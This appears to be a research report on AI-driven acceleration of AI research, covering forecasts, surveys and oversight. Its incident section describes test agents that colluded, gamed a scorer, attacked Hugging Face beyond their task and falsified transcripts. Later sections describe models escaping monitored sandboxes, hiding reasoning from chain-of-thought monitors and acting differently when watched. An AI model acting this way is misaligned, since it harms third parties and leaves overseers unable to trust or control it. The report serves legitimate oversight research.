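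METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public cannot check the 80% figure.

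Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate the speedup in labour it would require. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If methods provided half to two-thirds of earlier progress, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of that faster improvement.

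But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important in a Cobb–Douglas model, labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months labour has to be faster still, perhaps 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour had a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the required speedup would be the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If experimental compute grew faster than before, the required speedup would be lower. Cotra's argument is more useful for showing how a company could speed up its researchers enormously and only double its rate of progress.

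### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures progress without relying on staff opinion or a choice of benchmarks. A company gives the model text that it was not trained on and records the probability the model assigns to each piece that actually comes next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that log-perplexity, the form OpenAI reports, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A value of 0.99 therefore means a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37% for the correct continuation, and 0.76 means 47%.

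On 22 November, OpenAI published its models' scores on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have scored below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes under eight months at the new one. Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite, that the same growth in compute lowers the loss by less and less.

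The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.5 was also only about as good at prediction as the much older GPT-4.5. Some of the break may therefore come from OpenAI returning to a kind of research it had neglected.

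### What could explain the break

One possibility, which worries Toby Ord, is that the measurement is faulty. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. Another concern is that the scores do not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden progress and made the old trend look too flat. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so this alone cannot explain a sharp fall two years later.

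More compute is an obvious possible explanation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. This supports METR's view that bigger training runs did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, but OpenAI may have done something different.

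People may also have found better methods or better training data. The test consists of code, so just having a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss without an equal gain elsewhere.

The remaining candidate explanation is AI labour, which would matter most for the feedback loop. OpenAI says that its agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. The timing suggests that AI labour cannot fully explain the acceleration. The break came in February, with models that were products of earlier research, and the hours run by OpenAI's agents did not match the hours worked by its people until June. AI could have sustained an acceleration that people began, which is also METR's tentative account of events at Anthropic.

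The loss record does not show that AI in general is improving seven times as fast as before. METR points out that broader capability indices have not broken from their trends the way OpenAI's loss has. In a note of 5 December, it hypothesizes that this gap exists because models differ in how well they use additional output, the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

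A simpler reason for caution is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this objection while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
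| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. Loss is still a good way to follow one part of development, and a fall this steep is hard to dismiss, but it is much weaker evidence about the speed of development as a whole.

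### What the companies gain from these figures

Anthropic released several of these figures while preparing to go public, and a company that speeds up its own research looks like a good investment. OpenAI had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI defines an intern as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. That definition fairly describes what OpenAI's data show, but it is much less than the name may suggest.

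Companies can also have reasons to report less acceleration. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

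So the bias could go either way, and a reader cannot correct for it by discounting every claim. Not every disclosure is self-serving, either. OpenAI's loss record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage.

Outside assessors provide a useful but limited check. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it. METR could say when redactions affected its findings, but Anthropic decided what the public could read. The conclusion that AI caused most of the speedup therefore rests on METR's judgement, and nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis.

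### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. They intend people to read them together, because none tracks automation perfectly. Their main indicators include:

| Question | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on research tasks; randomised comparisons of people and AI |
| How much does it do in practice? | Staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
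| How has the organisation changed? | Number of researchers; distribution of compute; capital's share of research spending; what AI systems have permission to do |
| Does oversight keep up? | Reviews of errors that people missed; attempts by AI systems to subvert control |

Combinations of these figures can be more informative than single figures. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that would be a serious warning, though either change alone could be harmless. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, which can't be worked out from a total for the whole organisation. Headcount, compute and spending are among the easiest figures to collect. Retrospective studies of oversight take the most effort, because someone has to look back for mistakes that reviewers missed.

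Current law does not require most of this. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators it must report. This matters because companies use their best systems internally first, so research could become heavily automated before the public sees the model doing it. They suggest that companies should have to report, among other things, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, and how they decide to widen the use of internal systems. Companies could report some of this confidentially to governments and auditors.

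OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a law would need common definitions. Anthropic now reports a share of work, while OpenAI reports agent-workdays. Each company also measures pretraining loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

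## What researchers expect, and how past forecasts have fared

METR's conclusions about Anthropic depend on evidence that outsiders cannot see, which is a reason to ask AI researchers, some of whom work inside the companies, what they expect. Their answers vary a lot with how the question is worded and who is asked.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would amplify every other risk. Almost as many feared that institutions and human understanding would fall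 behind.

The participants largely agreed about the early stages. Seventeen described tools that get better at coding, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have called automated research a severe risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive growth. These views are compatible, since oversight could fail even without such growth. Participants also disagreed about timing, but none of the 14 core questions asked for a date.

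Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, so the two groups might disagree even if neither workplace had changed anyone's views.

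The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They did ask for recommendations of people who might disagree, and they do not claim to have found a consensus. If nobody who stayed away saw a serious risk, only 11% of the people invited would see one.

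The definition was also broad enough to cover any AI system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which coding agents already do. A participant who feared full autonomy could therefore have given the same answer as one who feared much better coding tools.

Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One forecaster said the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that motivated it. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Sceptics often preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments decide later what to do.

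### Larger surveys

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its questions about an intelligence explosion, including one on how likely this argument was to be about right: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and within five years this feedback could make technology advance far faster. The question assumes near-complete automation and covers technology as a whole, so someone could answer "very likely" while expecting automation to take 50 years, or expecting software to stall without new chips.

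That survey had 2,778 respondents. When Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% of the researchers contacted had responded, and that those unconcerned about AI might never have opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. The similar rates are reassuring about the mix of respondents, but they cannot show whether people who ignored the survey had different opinions.

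The wording of the questions may matter more than who answered. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of all occupations being fully automated only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to take either date literally. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the corresponding date in the 2022 survey.

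In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People may hold this policy preference because they worry about misuse or unemployment, even if they don't expect a feedback loop.

### A date from current trends

Forecasters can also calculate a date from a model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, gives a median estimate of 2032 for when AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research and development. In Kwa's model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows. People do the remaining tasks, which limits how fast research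 can proceed.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, raising the share from 37.5% to 99% takes a two-million-fold increase. Kwa initially has compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the two-million-fold increase would take 5.7 years, until about September 2031.

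The full model also includes automation speeding up research and compute growth slowing after 2029, but it gives nearly the same date, so it is mainly a forecast that current trends will continue. Kwa deliberately left out any tendency for capabilities to grow faster than exponentially on their own, so the model can't be used as evidence for an explosion. He calls his inputs "educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the work. He also thinks it is probably impossible to test the model on earlier data, because there was so little automation before 2025. Still, the result is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. The date moves beyond 2036 only if ideas quickly become harder to find and each further step of automation requires a very large gain in capability.

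### The forecast that full automation will come in 2027

The AI Futures Project expects automation much sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, even the most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

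METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). The group combined this estimate with other data in several ways:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
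| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on the same METR estimate or on other recent figures from Anthropic, so an error in those numbers would affect most of the table. METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

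Another problem with the February date is that even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that predicted the speedup makes sense if the model is sound and AI progress has been at the fast end of its range, but a miss this large is also a reason to think the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and came to no firm conclusion. Their date moves later when they also require the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

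The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Earlier that year, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Revisions this large suggest that nobody should plan around a single year.

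Company forecasts fall between these dates. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the company can decide what counts as success, as it did for its "research intern".

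### How the forecasts of the past 18 months turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions, including his own, with later events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

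| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
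| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2024 survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027.

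"Almost everyone" is an exaggeration, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a group's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The group was fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. His own forecast for the revenue of frontier companies in 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

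Todd attributes his own misses to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If other forecasters did the same, their errors are far from independent, and a dozen such errors are not much more informative than one. People who always predict fast progress also look skilful when progress is fast, so it is hard to tell whether company leaders knew more or were just more optimistic.

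### From benchmarks to feedback loops

None of the quantities in Todd's table measures the strength of the feedback loop. Even if *r* were 0.5 and automated research were bound to slow down, scores and revenue could beat expectations because companies bought more chips, hired more people or found a better way to train on mathematics. The biggest surprises also came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers in a way that it can't check a choice of research direction.

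The forecasting record is more relevant to how soon AI could do most research tasks, because this depends partly on coding and mathematical ability. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected AI to reach tasks that take a person 40 hours after about five more doublings of roughly four months each, which would have been in the spring of 2027. In METR's newer tests, which use different tasks, the best models could already do tasks that take a person about a working week in November 2026. Dismissing early automation because older surveys gave late dates would therefore be a mistake. Adding a fixed correction to today's forecasts would also be a mistake, because some forecasters have already adjusted for their errors, as Todd had by the end of 2025.

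There are few forecasts of acceleration itself. In a METR study from August 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts and superforecasters put the chance of effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 at 8% to 20%. That question is still open, but if METR is right about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's model underestimated acceleration. This is some evidence that people have underestimated the feedback loop as well as progress on benchmarks, but it comes from one company over about a year.

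### Interests on both sides

Company employees know more than outsiders about how fast research is moving, but they also own shares that become more valuable if investors believe that AI will soon improve itself. Financial interest does not explain everything they say, however, because more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking for the means to slow their industry down. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, and an early date makes the case for one more urgent. Academics have reputations to protect, and one interviewee suggested that they also fear losing funding if they take these scenarios seriously.

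Discounting every interested party would leave hardly anyone to ask. It would be more useful for insiders and sceptics to make competing predictions that can soon be checked. For example, they could forecast how long Anthropic's next few generations of models will take to develop, or whether METR will find in mid-2027 that progress at Anthropic is still only about twice as fast as it used to be. If the feedback loop is as strong as the forecasts for 2027 imply, METR should find a larger speedup.

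## Incidents and tests that show whether oversight keeps up

Fast AI progress would be less dangerous if people's ability to check AI systems improved just as fast. The third premise of the case for pacing is that this ability will improve more slowly, because automating AI research speeds up the sources of risk more than the checks on them. Several arguments support this premise, and the incidents and safety tests of 2026 provide some evidence about it.

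### Why oversight might fall behind

In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, while a company that relies on agents may employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them notice errors.

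Suppose a week's changes to a company's code contain 100 serious errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, so ten get through. If agents make ten times as many changes with the same error rate, reviewers have to catch 99% of the errors to keep the number that get through at ten.

Each decision may also matter more. Experience with one model is a decent guide to the next when the capability gap is small, but a worse guide if a single generation brings as much progress as several do now. A flawed model might also pass its flaws on, since models already help filter training data and grade the answers that later models learn from.

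Safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its success is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehaviour can look the same as one that has stopped misbehaving. Outside the companies, some defences depend on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, to use an example from Chan and colleagues' September paper, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. In cybersecurity, defenders could use AI as readily as attackers, although organisations may still be slow to act on what it finds.

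Lopsided progress could also weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on each other, which work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike first. A government that automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize more power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these checks may survive if AI capabilities spread widely. But this helps less when progress is fast. Rivals who stay four months behind a leader advancing ten times as fast as companies do now would trail by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

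Automation could also narrow the oversight gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can do some of the reviewing, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for the rest. However, a company that can oversee its agents may not do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work separately and use a particular flaw to obtain hidden data, the "flag". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and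 about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours they had a general way to produce the flags by cheating, but after reading about ExploitGym online they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained this way. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

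The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others ruined their chances on their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated for this reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

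They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The ones it found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that agents seemed motivated to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who relied on a falsified transcript would be misled whatever the motive.

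METR's investigation was short for an event of this size. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, left most of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the safeguards worked. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for these matters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings.

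### Warnings and monitors that OpenAI did not use

The first known message from one agent to others was sent on 12 May, during a training run. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

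OpenAI also had a tool that might have stopped the attack. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and AI monitors were already reading this "chain of thought" in many training runs and in most of the company's internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later found that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This finding probably overstates slightly how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI tested the system it had in August, which it had already improved with hindsight from the incident.

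The agents also lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. When OpenAI later gave a model ChatGPT's instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold.

So the incident is better evidence that a company can fail to use its existing oversight than that adequate oversight was impossible. A company in a hurry may be more likely to make this mistake, but OpenAI does not blame haste, and a slow company could make it too. Another finding better fits the claim that oversight lags behind. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their test environments for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI noticed the trend only when it looked back after the attack.

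### Milder cases, and what incidents can prove

Other organisations besides OpenAI have lost control of agents during tests. Anthropic investigated three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and Amodei describes incidents there and elsewhere in the industry as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test, and some of them took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest tests in response. In another case, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model tried to reach the institute's test infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

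The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Case reports can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Before July, someone could reasonably have doubted that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would find each other, divide up the work and break into another company. The 700 attackers found each other through the same message board, so they don't count as 700 independent failures. The best-documented cases also come from cybersecurity tests, in which agents have instructions to break into software and often lack the usual safeguards. To estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary research work, researchers would need to know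 how many agents did the work without incident and roughly how many incidents people missed.

Case reports cannot show that rapid AI progress caused the incidents. That would require comparing companies, or periods at one company, that had similar models and safeguards but progressed at different rates. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI suggest a more specific cause: giving persistent agents tasks they cannot complete and no acceptable way to stop.

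Amodei worries that in six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This scenario depends on capabilities growing while alignment and safeguards stay about as bad as they were in July. Tests that follow several generations of models can provide more evidence of whether that is happening than a single incident can.

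### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought is currently often the most useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they could see only a model's actions and final outputs.

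Reading a model's chain of thought works as oversight only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters and does not tailor it for the monitor. Both conditions weakened in 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on pre-release tests of new models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

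To test the first condition, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model had got beyond about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the tasks were almost too easy for Astra. Even so, the same researchers' earlier forecast was years too slow. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

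The second condition has also changed quickly. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out whatever researchers told them to omit. They still had trouble doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words, and the test does not show how often models would do it without instructions.

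AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI did not identify. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and that the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

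### The connection with pretraining

These results would support the case for pacing more strongly if faster AI progress itself made models harder to monitor. In work at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what it writes. Unwritten reasoning ability and control over written reasoning are both imperfect measures of monitorability, but Wang and colleagues expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models become more intelligent.

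In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with less monitorable chains of thought, and asks all frontier companies to publish their own data on this. The link matters because OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026. If the link holds, the acceleration that makes models more capable is also weakening one of the main ways of checking them. Automation could make this worse if models generate more of the data that later models learn from.

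Still, the evidence connects monitorability with capability, not with the speed of progress. A company that lowered its loss more slowly would run into the same problem later, but it would have more time to find another way of monitoring models. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", as the technology news site The Stack reported after GPT-6 Astra's release.

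### Evidence that the checks are improving

OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-6 Astra is well aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, points out that some of the main evidence came from reading its chain of thought. If models reveal less of their misbehaviour there, a monitor will find less of it even when just as much occurs. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Good results are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they would be for a model that was easier to monitor.

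The response to the incidents is more clearly encouraging. OpenAI paused some training and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work. These organisations needed weeks or a few months to fix problems they had already seen, which was fast enough this time because the damage was small. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published later in October, still concluded that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

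Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about what it then does. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the method does not directly teach the model to fool one. The paper tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had shortened it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is an open question whether the method would also work on a frontier model that no longer needs to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems.

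Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity, which Wang and colleagues mention as a possible source of evidence. This activity could reveal reasoning the model never writes down. So far, though, OpenAI has also relied on the chain of thought.

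## Proposed speed limits and their simulated effects

Slower progress would give researchers more time to find a substitute for chain-of-thought monitoring, but a speed limit has to apply to something that companies can control and outsiders can check. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means, and that favouring it is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. Four designs have received the most attention:

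| Design | What it limits | Who measures it | What triggers it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | The company, with outside checks | A more capable model | Make many small improvements; use unmonitored chips |
| Research compute cap | Share of compute spent on making AI more capable | The company and an auditor | Nothing; it applies from a set date | Label capabilities work as something else |
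| Safety-case or capability gate | Training or use of a risky model | A regulator or outside assessors | A capability or risk threshold | Write a persuasive case for an unsafe model |
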